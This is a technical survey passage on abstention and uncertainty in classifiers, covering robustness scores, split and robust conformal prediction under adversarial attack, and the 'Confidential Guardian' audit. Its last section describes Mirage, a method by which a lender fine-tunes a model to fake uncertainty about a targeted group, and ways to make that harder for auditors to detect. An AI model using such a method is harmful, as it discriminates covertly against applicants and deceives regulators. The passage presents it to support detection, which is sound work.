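*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compared average accuracy over all rejection rates on 14 real datasets. A local version of the robustness score, which perturbs each of the model's parameters separately, came first on six datasets with naive Bayes and on seven with generative forests, a type of model related to decision trees. With only 50 training examples and a fifth of their feature values corrupted, it came first on nine datasets with naive Bayes. Many margins were small, and on one set of heart scans it did clearly worse than most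 uncertainty scores. It looks useful when data are scarce or have shifted, but these experiments did not include deep networks or images. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) extends the calculation to other ways of perturbing these two kinds of model.

A version that works for any classifier with probabilities comes from Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*. With p_1 and p_2 as the two highest class probabilities, the score is

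r = (p_1 − p_2) / p_1

For a softmax network, this score equals 1 − exp(−logit gap), where the gap is between the top two logits. A gap of 2 gives a score of 0.86. It also guarantees that the true distribution favours the same label if the model's odds between any two events are wrong by a factor of less than exp(2), or about 7.4. But nobody can check that condition without knowing the true distribution.

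This score again ranks inputs as Chow's rule does when there are two classes, but the rankings can differ when there are ten. In the temperature example, the two ten-class images had logit gaps of 1.5 and 3.5 and confidences of 0.82 and 0.79. Their robustness scores are 0.78 and 0.97, which reverses their order. Changing the temperature can change the order by confidence but not the order by robustness score.

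Lassance and De Bock warn that the score may favour overconfident predictions, and recommend calibrating the model first. In their tests on tree-based models, accuracy rose as they rejected the least robust predictions. They also used the score to choose between two classifiers instead of abstaining. One such method beat the single best classifier on 11 of 15 datasets, mostly by small margins.

### Conformal prediction

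Conformal prediction does not need the probabilities to be right. It returns a set of labels for each input and uses labelled examples held out from training to decide how large the sets must be. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, set out the usual version, split conformal prediction:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly, such as 1 minus the probability of y.
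2. Compute the score of the true label for each of n held-out examples, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For an allowed miss rate α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. Give each new input the set of all labels with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 99 held-out examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, a set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A clear "1" with a probability of 0.84 gets the set {1}, while a scrawl with probabilities of 0.52 for "4" and 0.46 for "9" gets {4, 9}.

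The inputs that get several labels form an estimated ambiguous region. With two classes and q = 0.7, this region is the band of outputs from 0.3 to 0.7, and the held-out data determine its edges. A very accurate classifier might have q = 0.2, in which case a label needs a probability of at least 0.8 and an ambiguous input gets an empty set. An empty set is therefore as good a reason to abstain as a set with several labels.

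The guarantee is

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

It requires the held-out examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new example's true score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, not the share of inputs that get an answer. The guarantee averages over new inputs and over possible held-out samples, so coverage with a particular held-out sample can fall below the guaranteed level. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) gives the distribution of this coverage under mild assumptions. For 99 held-out examples and α = 0.1, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points.

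Average coverage can also be high when coverage inside an uncertainty region is low. If the sets contain the true label for 95% of the inputs outside the region and 45% of those inside it, and a tenth of all inputs fall inside, average coverage is still 90%. The guarantee also doesn't extend to retrained copies as a group. Each copy can have its own threshold and reach 90% coverage, yet one may output {4} and another {9} for the same image.

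Abstaining whenever the prediction set has several labels doesn't limit the error rate on the remaining inputs, called the selective risk, to α. With two classes, a set that holds both labels always contains the true one, so all the misses fall on the other inputs. If 20% of inputs get both labels, the rest get one, and 10% of all sets miss, the selective risk is 0.10/0.80 = 12.5%.

### Conformal sets under attack

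*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that an attacker breaks exchangeability, because an altered input no longer comes from the same source as the clean held-out data. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that coverage fell drastically even when the change was too small to see.

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for every change up to a chosen length ε. The usual method replaces each label's score with a lower bound on its score anywhere within ε of the input. The clean image is within ε of the altered one, so if the true label's score on the clean image is below the threshold, its lower bound on the altered image is too, and the label stays in the set. Wrong labels also get lower scores, so the sets grow. For example, if the score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance and ε is 0.1, a label with a score of 0.75 gets a lower bound of 0.65 and enters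 the set if the threshold is 0.7.

Massena and colleagues build networks with a known limit of this kind on their steepness, so the bound takes almost no computation. For people who want small sets, they also offer the option of keeping the ordinary sets and computing how far an attack could lower their coverage. This requires a second held-out sample. They found that two earlier guarantees for ordinary sets were wrong because their calculations reused the first sample.

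Other methods use randomised smoothing, which normally needs many noisy versions of each input. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, reduced the number of versions from about 10,000 to 150 for a CIFAR-10 image, with smaller sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues then reduced it to one. They add noise once to every held-out and new input, and bound the loss of coverage directly. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, an attack of L2 length r can lower a coverage of β to no less than

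Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ)

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a coverage of 90% can fall to 78%. To guarantee 90% under attack, one sets the threshold for 96.3% on clean data.

On ImageNet, the sets were about as large as those the previous method produced with 64 to 128 noisy versions. Processing 1,000 images with a large vision transformer took 33 seconds, compared with an estimated 71 minutes for the previous method with 128 versions. However, the sets vary more between runs, and the guarantee holds on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

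A guarantee for r = 0.25 is useful because changes of that length in the closest direction reduced the accuracy of Paiton and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network to almost zero. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that methods based on steepness limits or verifiers work at lengths about a tenth as large, such as 0.02.

Prediction sets can have high coverage and still be too large to use. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) measured coverage and set size under attack on CIFAR-100. Coverage was between 88.4% and 90.6% for all six kinds of adversarial training, but the sets averaged 57.6 labels with the weakest kind and 17.0 with the best. Even with an average of 17 labels out of 100, a person would have to review nearly every image.

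*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) avoids the growth caused by bounding scores by computing the scores from a representation of network traffic that the attacker's permitted changes do not affect. This gives an exact guarantee, but it is hard to see how the method would carry over to images when an attacker can change every pixel.

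### Artificial uncertainty

The owner of a classifier can also abuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its network less confident about them and sends them into a long review as "uncertain" cases. The paper calls the targeted inputs an uncertainty region, but the lender chooses this region, and retrained copies of the network need not disagree in it.

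Their attack, Mirage, fine-tunes the network with the ordinary loss outside the region. Inside it, the loss pulls the output towards a nearly even distribution in which the correct label keeps a small lead:

target for the correct label = ε + (1 − ε)/K

Each of the other K − 1 labels gets (1 − ε)/K. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4. The hard labels hardly change, so an audit of accuracy would find nothing:

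| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy in the group, before and after | ECE on all data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.16% | 93.61%, 93.73% | 0.94%, 2.92% |
| Income above $50,000 | Married, in professional jobs | 8.39% | 76.32%, 76.25% | 1.09%, 2.34% |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.92% | 61.68%, 61.75% | 6.71%, 17.28% |
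| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.00% | 91.98%, 92.15% | 6.62%, 18.21% |

The network is wrong about only 6% of the targeted loan applicants. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, labeling the whole group would give a lower expected loss than referring it. Chow's rule refers them all because the network's confidence is near 0.6.

The attack can be detected because the network is right much more often than its confidence implies. The proposed check, Confidential Guardian, looks for this mismatch on a reference dataset supplied by an auditor. It tests each confidence bin separately because a small group may barely change the overall ECE. For the loans, the calibration error in the targeted bin was 11.4 percentage points.

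The lender might refuse to reveal its network or report false confidences for the audit. Confidential Guardian addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to one network, then proves that this network produced the probabilities for the reference data and that the calibration error in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the network passed.

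A failed check justifies investigation but doesn't prove abuse, because networks trained without the attack can also be badly calibrated. A pass means little if the reference data contain few people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed that group's examples from the reference data, the attack became much harder to detect. A lender can also make the attack harder to detect by choosing a larger ε, but this separates the targeted applicants less clearly from everyone else.

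The time and communication needed for the proof also limit the check. The proof took 0.42 seconds per reference example for the loan network, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication for the network that predicted age. At that rate, 1,000 reference photographs would take almost four days.
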